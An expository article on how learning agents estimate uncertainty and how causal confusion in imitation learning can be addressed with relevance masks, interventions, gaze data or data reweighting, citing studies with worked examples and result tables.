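# Causal confusion and invariant features: limiting an agent's uncertainty to what affects its reward

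## Why an agent's uncertainty can stay high over things that do not matter

Many learning agents, from warehouse robots to programs that play video games, choose actions by predicting how much reward each will bring. They learn to make these predictions from training data, which never covers every situation. Designers therefore often have the agent estimate its uncertainty and act more carefully where the estimate is high.

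The safeguard can also stop an agent over changes that don't affect its task. A robot that learned to pick up cups in a room with white walls may stop in a room with green ones because the camera image is unlike anything in its training data, even though the colour makes no difference to the grasp. One proposed remedy is to compute uncertainty only over the features that cause reward and ignore those that merely accompany it. This requires a *relevance mask*, a list that marks each feature as counted or ignored. Researchers disagree about how to obtain such a list, and some doubt that an agent needs one.

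An agent's uncertainty can be *epistemic*, coming from a lack of knowledge, or *aleatoric*, coming from randomness in the world. The right data would reduce only the first kind. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a theoretical study of how agents should gather information, illustrates both with arcade games. An agent starting an unknown game has epistemic uncertainty about how the game behaves. If the game turns out to be Tetris, the agent also has aleatoric uncertainty about the next piece, whose shape stays random however long the agent plays.

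Engineers usually estimate the epistemic part by training an ensemble of models on the same data from different random starting points and comparing their predictions. If two models of a coin both give heads a probability of one half, their predictions agree, and the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives heads a probability of one and the other gives it zero, the average is still one half, but the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and a single toss will show which model is wrong. *Outcome disagreement* is the spread among an ensemble's predictions of an action, reward or value.

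A *novelty score* measures how unlike the training data an input looks, whatever its effect on the task. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a popular one. A neural network with random, frozen weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the images the agent has met. The score is the second network's error, which is small on familiar images and large on unfamiliar ones. The procedure doesn't use reward, so a repainted wall can raise the score as much as a missing cup.

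### How uncertainty turns into caution

The most direct route runs through planning. Many agents plan with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action, so that they can try actions out in simulation first. Such a model may be badly wrong where the data were thin, and a planner in search of high reward is apt to find those errors and exploit them. Under *pessimistic planning* the agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward before it chooses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

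r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here s is the state, a the action, r the predicted reward, u the model's uncertainty, and λ sets how much uncertainty lowers the score. With λ = 1, a grasp with predicted reward 1 and uncertainty 0.1 scores 0.9. If a green wall raises the uncertainty to 1.2, the same grasp scores −0.2, which is worse than standing still.

What u measures is not fully settled. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest standard deviation in the ensemble as u, and warns that such penalties need careful tuning and may restrict later exploration. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), earlier authors have variously interpreted the penalty as aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty or both, and the variance of an ensemble combines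 the two.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, work out a stricter version for an idealised agent. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world models, keeps the most likely ones until they cover, say, 95% of the total, and follows the policy whose worst result among those models is best. If it estimates that a mentor could do sufficiently better than this worst case, it lets the mentor choose. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an unprecedented event, and that the designers need not list the dangerous events beforehand. The guarantee intentionally covers harmless new events as well as disasters, since "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty". They also prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero, provided that the true environment is among the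 models considered. But this result concerns the limit of infinite experience, and the agent's calculations may be intractable.

Other designs add a monitor that can stop or override the agent. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state, a short list of numbers. An ensemble of models then predicts the next latent state. If their predictions disagree by more than a threshold, the filter treats the predicted situation as a failure, like a toppled block tower, and a fallback policy takes over before the robot gets there. To keep randomness out of the measure of disagreement, the method takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the coin example, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the two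 models that agree and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the two that contradict each other. Seo and colleagues warn that a filter can become overly conservative if it counts randomness as ignorance or if its threshold is too strict.

They set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that uses held-out data to pick a cut-off so that a chosen share of familiar cases falls below it. This limits false alarms only on familiar data, so the limit does not apply to the case at issue, an unfamiliar room with green walls. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same gap in *CheckVLA*. Their monitor makes a robot replan when events depart from the predicted course, but their bound on needless interventions does not extend to shifts in the data.

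A robot can also ask a person for help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, a planning method that uses a calibrated cut-off to reduce a list of candidate actions to the plausible ones. The robot proceeds if only one action remains and asks for help if several do. These requests take people's time. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) reports that a learned rule for asking made fewer unnecessary requests than fixed thresholds, although users trusted the threshold alerts slightly more.

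Harmless novelty can set off any trigger that responds to unfamiliarity, making the agent pause, retreat or call for help unnecessarily. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and teach operators to disregard alerts. The second problem is arguably worse, because operators then disregard alerts about real hazards too. In *PATCH*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that one novelty score flagged 78% of harmless static changes around a real robot. *EqC* (2026), a study of robots that monitor their own competence, points out that a robot may cope well with a strange scene and may also drop things in an ordinary one.

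Better estimates of unfamiliarity would not fix this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined detectors built on supervised models and found that some equate unfamiliar input with high uncertainty, and others with distance from the training features. Larger models, more data and better representations of epistemic uncertainty did not remove the resulting errors.

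### Randomness, and detail that never runs out

Irrelevant uncertainty was an early problem in research on curiosity. A curious agent earns a bonus where its model predicts badly, while a cautious agent subtracts a similar quantity from its reward. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes both uses of ensemble disagreement. Plan2Explore rewards disagreement so that the agent seeks out the unknown, and the planner MOPO penalises ensemble uncertainty so that the agent avoids it.

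The best-known failure of curiosity is the *noisy TV problem*. In a thought experiment described by Burda and colleagues, an agent earns a bonus for errors in predicting the next image. It stays in front of a television showing static because those errors never shrink. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by placing a television in a maze and letting the agent control it, which greatly slowed the agent's search. The same static can keep a cautious agent away if its penalty for uncertainty counts randomness, because the penalty will be as high after a million frames as after ten.

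Prediction error on static stays high however much data comes in, and several remedies use this to recognise static. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, split prediction error into noise, bias and variance, train a network to predict the noise along with the next image, and subtract that noise from the bonus. They tested this on handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same image again and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Ordinary prediction error kept favouring the random transitions, but subtracting the predicted noise led to similar bonuses for both kinds. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, instead reward improvement in the model's predictions, which static does not bring.

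Ensembles also perform well despite irrelevant noise. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, added a noisy television to three tasks in a simulated grid of rooms. Two methods based on ensemble disagreement kept completing the tasks, while the success rates of methods without an ensemble dropped to near zero. Random network distillation was one of the methods that failed, even though its designers had chosen a prediction problem free of randomness. It probably failed because every frame of static is a new image.

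If a channel shows a new wallpaper pattern every minute instead of static, the agent can learn each pattern and reduce its error, but then the next one arrives. This uncertainty is strictly epistemic, so subtracting noise doesn't remove it. In an ensemble that predicts whole images, the models' predictions will differ for each new pattern, and a bonus for learning progress will reward the agent again each time it learns one.

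Writers often conflate random noise with details that are learnable but irrelevant. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* uses the noisy TV as an example of the "curse of curiosity", the danger that an agent spends its lifetime gathering irrelevant information. The danger is real, since fully identifying a complex environment takes an intractably large or even infinite number of bits. But once the agent recognises the TV's static as noise, it has nothing more to learn from it. An agent with a perfect estimate of its epistemic uncertainty would ignore the static but still study the wallpaper.

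To ignore irrelevant details such as wallpaper, an agent needs a notion of what matters. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* uses an example from a 1966 paper by Howard to show that the amount of information is not enough. If losing all one's assets and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information, even though they differ in importance. The paper proposes giving the agent a "learning target", a limited body of knowledge that takes a modest number of bits to acquire and still supports a policy close to the best. In *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), the agent chooses its own target.

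Irrelevant detail also harms the world model itself. *StarWM* (2026) tests DreamerV3, a world model that learns by reconstructing its images, on scenes in which an object's shape mattered and its position did not. DreamerV3 encoded the position with high precision, but after fifteen imagined steps, a probe could read the shape correctly from its internal state only 67.6% of the time. The result was worse with more complex distractions.

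*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) shows why an agent should not ignore everything it cannot predict. A feature can be independent of its own past and outside the agent's control, and still determine which action is best. For example, drivers have to look at a traffic light even if it changes at random and they cannot predict it. Most proposals therefore base the relevance mask on causes instead of predictability.

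### A small causal graph

Suppose that the cup robot trained in two rooms. One has white walls and a low shelf, so the cups stand within reach. The other has blue walls and a high shelf, so they do not. An arrow below means that one variable affects another:

wall colour ← room → cup position → grasp → reward

The grasp is a *causal parent* of reward, meaning it affects reward directly, with no other modelled variable in between. Cup position is a *reward-relevant cause*, a variable that affects reward either directly or through other variables, but it is not a parent of reward. Wall colour is a *spurious correlate*, a feature that correlates with the outcome in the training data without causing it, so no chain of arrows leads from it to reward. They correlate because the room determines both the wall colour and the shelf. A variable that affects two others is a confounder, and the room is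 a *hidden confounder* if nobody recorded which room the robot was in.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Repainting the blue room white is an intervention on wall colour. It cuts the arrow from room to colour and leaves the rewards unchanged. Moving a cup from the high shelf to the low one intervenes on cup position, and the rewards change. Someone who only watches the robot work can't separate the two effects, because colour and position always change together.

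The same problem arises for an agent that never predicts reward. *Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. If the expert reached for cups only in the white room, "reach when the walls are white" fits the demonstrations as well as "reach when the cup is near". *Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on spurious correlates instead of causes, which leads to failure when the correlation no longer holds. An agent that gives weight to both rules avoids that error, but it doesn't know whether to reach for a near cup in a blue room.

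### Two features and one hundred cases

A linear model makes the size of the effect visible. Let

reward = w₁ × cup + w₂ × wall + noise

where cup is +1 for a cup within reach and −1 otherwise, and wall is +1 for white and −1 for blue. Before any data, the two weights are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise also has variance 1. The robot then sees 100 cases, and in every one of them the two features are equal, both +1 or both −1.

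The test case is (1, −1), a near cup in a blue room. Its expected reward is w₁ − w₂, which has variance 1 + 1 = 2 before training. (Noise would add 1 to the variance of any single reward, but no method can remove that aleatoric part.) Every training reward is ±(w₁ + w₂) plus noise, so the data give information only about the sum of the weights. Under this prior, the sum gives no information about the difference, so the variance is still 2 after 100 training cases.

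The same result holds for any number of cases n. The precision matrix of the weights, which is the inverse of their covariance, has 1 + n on the diagonal and n off it. Its eigenvalues are 1 + 2n in the direction (1, 1) and 1 in the direction (1, −1). More data of this kind therefore increase the precision in the first direction without limit but leave it unchanged in the second. With n = 100, the variance for a near cup in the white room falls to 2/201, or about 0.01.

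If a mask keeps only cup position, the model has one weight, all 100 cases help estimate it, and the variance is 1/101. Suppose instead that the model keeps both features and they vary independently in training, with each of the four combinations appearing 25 times. Each weight then has variance 1/101, and the variance for the test case is 2/101.

The table also shows the predicted rewards, assuming true weights of 1 for the cup and 0 for the wall and averaging out the noise. The last column applies the penalty formula with λ = 1 and the standard deviation as u.

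| Features counted | Training data | Predicted reward for (1, −1) | Variance | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and wall | None | 0 | 2 | −1.41 |
| Cup and wall | 100 cases, features always equal | 0 | 2 | −1.41 |
| Cup only | The same 100 cases | 0.99 | 1/101 | 0.89 |
| Cup and wall | 100 cases, features vary independently | 0.99 | 2/101 | 0.85 |

If standing still scores 0, the robot in the second row leaves the cup where it is, and the robots in the last two rows pick it up. Once the data vary enough, disagreement about outcomes falls without the mask, and adding the mask only reduces the variance from 2/101 to 1/101. A novelty score can still jump when the robot sees a green wall, however many white and blue walls it has seen, because no training image was green. If green had the value 3 on the colour scale, the linear model's variance would be only (1 + 9)/101, or about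 0.1, compared with 10 before training. This result depends on the model being linear. The members of an ensemble of neural networks may extrapolate to green in different ways and so still disagree.

The masked model in the third row is less trustworthy than its score suggests. It was trained on the same 100 cases as the full model, so the drop in variance from 2 to 1/101 came entirely from the mask. Suppose the mask is wrong, and blue walls mark a room where the robot is penalised for touching anything, so that the true weights are 0 for the cup and 1 for the wall. The training data would look the same, and the cup-only model would still predict 0.99 for the test case, with a standard deviation of 0.10. But the true expected reward would be −1, about twenty standard deviations away. The full model predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the true value is within one standard deviation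 whichever feature matters. A wall-only mask would produce a model as confident as the cup-only one, but with the opposite prediction. The 100 cases give no reason to prefer either mask, though an agent could average over several masks and keep some of its uncertainty.

A learned encoder acts as a mask even when nobody designed it as one, because later components cannot use the information it drops. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies what happens when a safe state and a dangerous one share a single latent state. A filter that must rarely accept a dangerous state then has to reject both. A bad mask can therefore make an agent reckless, or it can restore the excessive caution that the mask was supposed to remove.

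Researchers have proposed several ways to get the mask right or do without one. Some hold that the agent must intervene, because the cup and the wall stay correlated if it only observes. Others attribute the problem to narrow data and expect broader coverage to solve it without causal reasoning. A statistical approach is to compare data from several environments and keep the relations that hold in all of them, on the assumption that causes have the same effects when conditions change. State abstraction keeps only the parts of the state that affect present or future reward in the task. Still others would leave the features alone and measure uncertainty about the decision itself, so that a doubt counts only if it affects what the agent should do.

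## The view that an agent must intervene to find the causes

The case for intervention comes from research on imitation, in which an agent copies an expert's actions without knowing the reasons for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example in which two identical neural networks learn to drive by behaviour cloning from the same recordings of a human driver. Network A's images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only B drives well. Network A has learned to brake when the light is on, so a pedestrian in the road does not make it start braking.

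The light is an effect of braking, but network A uses it as if it were a cause. Testing the network on further recordings would not reveal the mistake, because a human is still driving in them and the light still comes on when the human brakes. Once the network drives, its own actions determine when the light comes on, and the correlation no longer holds. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, since they influence both the light and the next action. Some later authors deny that any confounder is present.

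The telltale sign of causal confusion is that more information makes the imitator perform worse. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in five standard tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They added the expert's previous action to what the policy could see, as an extra number in the first two tasks and as a small symbol on the screen in the games. Policies given this information either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never earned it. In Pong, the policy with the extra symbol predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings more accurately but played worse.

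Their evidence from a more realistic setting is a table in another group's paper, *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. The policies received a front view and an overhead view of the road. In one version, the overhead view also showed where the car had just been. Wang and colleagues ran each policy ten times at each of eight new locations and let the game's own driver intervene when the car got stuck.

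| Overhead view | Validation perplexity | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Perplexity here means the error in predicting the expert's actions on held-out data, so lower is better. The policy with history predicted the expert better, but it drove about half as far between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. The same happened when the overhead view always had north at the top. History lowered the perplexity from 0.969 to 0.853 but raised collisions from 2.46 to 6.60.

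The table is somewhat weaker evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic imitation than de Haan and colleagues claim. They call it strong, but the collision rates varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), and Wang and colleagues attributed the result to overfitting, without mentioning causes. When Wang and colleagues added a road map instead of the history, collisions rose to 4.12 and perplexity rose slightly, to 1.010, so extra input can harm driving without the misleading improvement in prediction. A direct test would have been to alter the history shown to a trained policy and see whether its actions changed.

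### Why observation was not enough

Algorithms already existed for finding causes in recorded data. A common one, the PC algorithm, checks which variables remain associated once others are taken into account. When applied to imitation, it would identify a feature as a cause of the expert's action only if the feature provided information about the action beyond what the previous state and action gave.

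De Haan and colleagues ran this check on MountainCar. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the spurious correlate carried 0.654, so raw correlation could not distinguish the causes from the correlate. Conditioning on the previous state and action reduced these figures to 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the causes and 0.027 for the spurious correlate. The algorithm would therefore identify nothing in the state as a cause of the action.

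The check fails because MountainCar is deterministic. The previous state and action fix the car's present position and speed, so the present features add no information, even though the expert responds to them. The PC algorithm relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. Deterministic motion violates that assumption, as do fixed parts of the scene, such as the car's frame. De Haan and colleagues concluded that in such cases the learner has to intervene. If someone switched the brake light on by hand, the driver would not brake, which would show that the light does not cause braking.

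### One network for every mask

Their method starts from a list of n features, each of which may or may not affect the expert's action. That gives 2ⁿ possible relevance masks: four for the cup robot's two features, and more than a billion for the 30 features in their version of Pong. Training a separate policy for each mask would be hopeless, so they train a single network that takes the mask as an input:

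π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of features, G is the mask, a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so a zero in G deletes the corresponding feature. Each training step draws a mask at random and trains the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining features. After training, the network can act on any of the 2ⁿ hypotheses about which features matter.

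The next step is to find situations in which the hypotheses lead to different actions. The method scores each state by

D(X) = E_G[ KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X)) ]

where π_mix is the average of the policies over all masks, E_G is an average over masks, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Take only two masks for the cup robot, "cup only" and "wall only". For a near cup in a white room, both might give reaching a probability of 0.9, and the score is 0. For a near cup in a blue room, the first might say 0.9 and the second 0.1. Their average is 0.5, and the score is 0.53 bits.

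This is a form of outcome disagreement, and the formula is equivalent to the one in Seo and colleagues' safety filter. But the members of this ensemble differ in which features they may use, not in their random starting points, so a high score means that the choice of mask affects what the agent should do.

The method then has two ways to choose a mask. In the first, the agent follows the average policy for a while, picks out the states with the highest scores and asks the expert what to do in them. A mask does well if its policy agrees with the expert's answers. In the second, the agent selects a mask, follows its policy for a whole episode, records the total reward and repeats this with other masks. The second way needs no expert, only the total reward for each episode.

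Trying a billion masks is still impractical, so the method gives each feature a weight and estimates a mask's quality as the sum of the weights of the features it keeps. A linear regression updates the weights after each trial. Later trials use promising masks more often, and at the end the method selects the most probable mask. With 30 features, the method has to learn only 30 weights and a constant. However, a simple sum cannot represent two features that are useful only together.

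Neither method sets a feature directly, as switching the brake light on by hand would. The agent changes its own policy, which leads it into states where the light and the brake no longer go together as they did for the expert. De Haan and colleagues describe the trial runs as indirect intervention and show that the search for a mask can also be written as a reinforcement learning problem. A sceptic could say that the reward accounts for much of the success, and that the agent has mostly found a policy that scores well.

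### Results and limits

On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes brought the reward close to that of a policy that had never seen the previous action. De Haan and colleagues checked that the final masks kept the true causes and dropped the spurious correlate. They compared the method with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains an imitator until its behaviour in the environment is hard to distinguish from the expert's. GAIL did equally well on Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes. Adding the previous action made no significant difference to GAIL, which suggests that enough practice in the environment can prevent causal confusion without a search for causes.

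In the Atari games, a separate network compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and the masks applied to those numbers. The trial runs improved the scores in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the scores matched those of a policy that used the same compression and had no misleading symbol on the screen. For Pong, de Haan and colleagues replaced the features that the mask had dropped with random values and turned the result back into images. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, and only the symbol changed.

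Expert queries did less well. On MountainCar and Hopper they helped after a few questions, whereas DAgger, an older method that asks the expert about states the imitator reaches, needed hundreds of questions on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On Atari the queries were ineffective. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. That matters for a relevance mask, which is supposed to contain the causes of reward, because a feature can affect what an expert does out of habit without affecting the score.

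The method also requires *disentangled* features, in which each number describes one aspect of the scene. If one number mixes cup position with wall colour, no mask can keep the first and drop the second. To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues rotated the three numbers that describe MountainCar's state, so that each became a blend of all three. This lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 trial runs, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries.

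Trial runs create two further problems for a cautious agent. First, each run lets a possibly wrong mask control the agent, and one candidate mask for the car makes it wait for the brake light before braking. De Haan and colleagues suggest trial runs for cases where it would be unsafe to put a human expert in the situations the learner might encounter, but the learner still has to encounter them. Second, an agent that stops whenever it sees a green wall never makes the run that would show the wall is harmless.

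The other difficulty is that the method discards its uncertainty. While it still uses many masks, the disagreement score is high exactly where the choice between them matters. The method then keeps only the most probable mask, which removes the disagreement even if that mask is wrong. Averaging over several masks instead would need no extra training, because the network already contains a policy for each one.

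### Setting the starting state

Whoever collects demonstrations can usually decide how each one begins. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this control to find a mask without needing rewards, further questions to the expert or trial runs by the learner. They intervene by choosing each demonstration's starting state at random, then let the expert proceed.

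A statistical test then checks whether each observed feature depends on some part of the starting state that also affects the expert's actions over the next few steps. If not, the mask drops the feature. For the cup robot, someone would place cups at random heights in both rooms before calling in the expert. Wall colour would then be unrelated to cup height, and the expert's reach would not depend on the room, so the mask would drop wall colour. It would keep the cup's shadow, even if the expert never looks at the shadow, because the shadow and the expert's reach both depend on the cup's position.

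Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the procedure will almost surely never drop a feature that affects the expert. Its only errors are to keep features that don't, such as the shadow, and these errors are safer for a cautious agent. The proof assumes that the causal relations stay the same over time, that the expert attends only to information from the underlying state, that the expert responds within a known number of steps, and that the probabilities meet a technical smoothness condition.

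They tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. In each, a coloured mark in the corner of the image revealed the expert's previous action. The masked policies did much better than ordinary behaviour cloning. On the pole task, they came close to a policy for which a person had covered the mark. They fell further short on the arm task, probably because the features were imperfectly disentangled. The method doesn't require knowledge of the causal graph, but someone must be able to set the starting state across its whole range and measure it, which is easier in a simulator than in the real world. The method also works only when the agent can observe the confusing features, so it can't handle hidden confounders.

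### Trial runs with robot arms

*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the trial-run method to a pair of simulated robot arms. One arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places on the table. In tests without these extra cubes, the standard policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. The paper's version, Causal-ACT, chose a mask after 50 trial runs and succeeded in 82% of these tests. Most of the improvement came after the arm touched the red cube. Both policies touched it in almost 90% of tests, but the standard policy lifted it in 54% and Causal-ACT in 84%.

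Chen and colleagues argue that the features need not be disentangled. They prove that even if features influence one another, an action is still a well-defined function of its causes. The proof does not show that a search will find those causes. Their image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, each with its own entry in the mask, and 50 runs cannot determine that many weights. A mask chosen at random reached 0.48, about twice the standard policy's rate, so part of the gain probably comes from training with random masks rather than from identifying causes.

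Chen and colleagues also tried the standard policy with more varied demonstrations, in which the number, colour and position of the extra cubes changed. Its success rate then ranged from 0.34, when nearly every scene had six extra cubes, to 0.91, when all numbers from one to six were equally common. Causal-ACT does not need those demonstrations, but someone must be able to score the robot's attempts. The extra cubes must also differ from the training scene during those attempts. If all six stay in their usual places, a policy that depends on them can earn full reward, so more trial runs will not reveal the dependence.

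*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses trial runs differently, to identify which demonstrations caused a failure. A real robot pulled a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement mostly occurred with one background colour. One method compared failed states with successful ones and attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when they occurred. A second method, Cupid, traced them to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background. Rebalancing the data accordingly gave a success rate of 84% without removing any feature.

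### Asking someone who knows the causes

Other researchers avoid the search by recording more about the expert. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) uses an eye tracker to record where human players look. Players tend to look at the ball rather than at a symbol in the corner, so their gaze roughly shows what matters. During training, an extra penalty pushes the network to respond most strongly to the parts of the image that the human looked at, and the finished policy needs no eye tracker.

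They recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. In versions that showed the previous action on screen, the method scored on average 27.1% above behaviour cloning, compared with 12.8% for the next best method of the same type. The gain varied between games, and two showed practically none. In a driving simulator, the gain was 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. *GazeAct* (2026) suggests that the improvement comes from the human information, because robot policies did better on every task with real gaze than with a computer's guess at the eye-catching regions, a fixed central region or equal weight everywhere.

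The approach assumes that the expert's gaze depends only on the causes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that people are sometimes distracted, and that their method does not address the copying of past actions over time. Gaze also shows where a person is looking, but not which features they are using. A person who looks at a cup to judge its position also sees its colour, so a change of colour could still confuse the robot.

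In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues let the teacher indicate more explicitly which objects matter. The teacher sticks small printed markers on some of them before a demonstration and names others aloud while guiding the robot. The software blacks out the rest of each image and trains the policy on what is left. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full image, so the robot can later work without markers or instructions.

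Ten people tried this by teaching a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes they gave about eleven ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues then trained policies on seven minutes of each kind of data. The policy succeeded in over 77% of tests with the extra information and about 40% without it. Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before, so novices might find it harder to know what to mark. The teacher has to name every relevant object, because the method blacks out any that are left out and later training doesn't restore them.

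*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human with a vision-language model, an AI system trained on images and text. The model identifies the task and the objects present from sample frames of a demonstration, then selects the objects that matter for the expert's action at each stage, such as a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement. The mask therefore changes with the situation, unlike a fixed list of features. Gong and colleagues report improvements over behaviour cloning of 104% in simulated driving and 50% with a real robot arm. Their method also outperformed methods that had human gaze data. It depends on the model being able to identify what is relevant from its training, which it may not be able to do for an unusual task.

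*ActGaze* (2026) needs no outside source of this kind. It alters parts of the image, measures how much a trained policy's predicted action changes, and uses the result to guide further training. This method improved performance on four real precision tasks. But because it changes the image and not the world, it reveals what the policy relies on, which may not be what matters. Applied to network A, it would identify the brake light as highly relevant. *ActGaze* acknowledges that biases in the first policy can persist through later rounds of training, and that its measurements are estimates of relevance, not strong evidence of causes.

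## The view that the fault lies in the data, not in causal reasoning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that imitators come to rely on misleading features such as the brake light, but deny that the problem has to do with cause and effect. They argue that the imitator has seen too little of certain situations, and that its own mistakes then lead it into them.

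Their argument starts from the definition of a confounder, which makes the association between two variables in recorded data differ from the one an experiment would find. If no confounder links the state s to the expert's action a, then

P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s)

where do(s) means that someone set the state from outside. Watching a state and setting it then lead to the same prediction of the expert's action. De Haan and colleagues treated the previous state and action as a confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner could observe both, and that they found no true confounder in any of the experiments. Given unlimited data covering every state, plain behaviour cloning would therefore recover the expert's rule without any intervention.

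Most stops end with the brake light on and the road clear, but real recordings contain few such moments, so a network that gets them all wrong still predicts most frames correctly. When the network drives, these moments become far more common than they were for the driver, because if it brakes once by mistake, the light comes on and it keeps braking. This is *covariate shift*, a change in how often inputs occur while the correct answer for each input, here releasing the brake when the road is clear, stays the same.

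### Three regimes

The harm from the shift depends on the problem. Suppose a task lasts T steps, the imitator disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's states, and each step of disagreement adds 1 to the loss. The imitator then makes about Tε mistakes while still in states the expert visits. In the worst case, each of these mistakes leaves it in unfamiliar states for the rest of the task and adds as much as T to the loss, so the total can reach T²ε.

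In what Spencer and colleagues call the Easy regime, the imitator's network can represent the expert's policy exactly. With enough data, ε then falls to zero, so no errors accumulate.

In the Hard regime, the network cannot represent the expert's policy, and the imitator reaches states that the expert never visited. The recordings don't show how to recover from those states, so the T²ε cost is unavoidable unless the expert can be asked what to do in them. DAgger queries the expert in this way, which lowers the bound to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to later costs if the expert acts from then on.

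Between these lies the Goldilocks regime. The network still cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state that the imitator will, at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the imitator and the expert visit the same state. An error rate of ε on the expert's states can then grow to at most Cε on the imitator's, which gives

extra cost ≤ min(TCuε, T²ε)

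With T = 100, ε = 0.001, u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 0.5, compared with 10 in the worst case. If C rises to 200, the first term is 20, so the worst-case bound of 10 applies.

Spencer and colleagues propose to remove the factor C with a family of methods called ALICE. One version runs the imitator in a simulator, estimates how much more often the imitator visits each state than the expert did, and weights the demonstrations accordingly. If the imitator sees a lit brake light and a clear road five times as often as the driver did, those frames get five times the weight. This version needs a good simulator but doesn't need to query the expert again. The case for ALICE is mainly theoretical, because behaviour cloning already performed almost as well as possible on the standard benchmarks.

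That result is evidence against the view of de Haan and colleagues. The table shows the average reward of policies that Spencer and colleagues trained on 25 demonstrations.

| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning | With the previous action added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 ± 111 | 4388 ± 495 | 4338 ± 792 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 | 4451 ± 1491 |
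| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 | 2919 ± 1968 |

De Haan and colleagues found that giving the policy the previous action hurt performance on tasks including MountainCar. Spencer and colleagues found no harm on MountainCar, which they attribute to stronger optimisation and a different network. Average performance on Walker2d and Ant did fall when the policy received the previous action, but the results vary too much to be sure of the effect. Spencer and colleagues also consider these benchmarks too easy to show the errors that build up in real driving. Their results therefore weaken the laboratory evidence for causal confusion, but don't establish what causes failures there.

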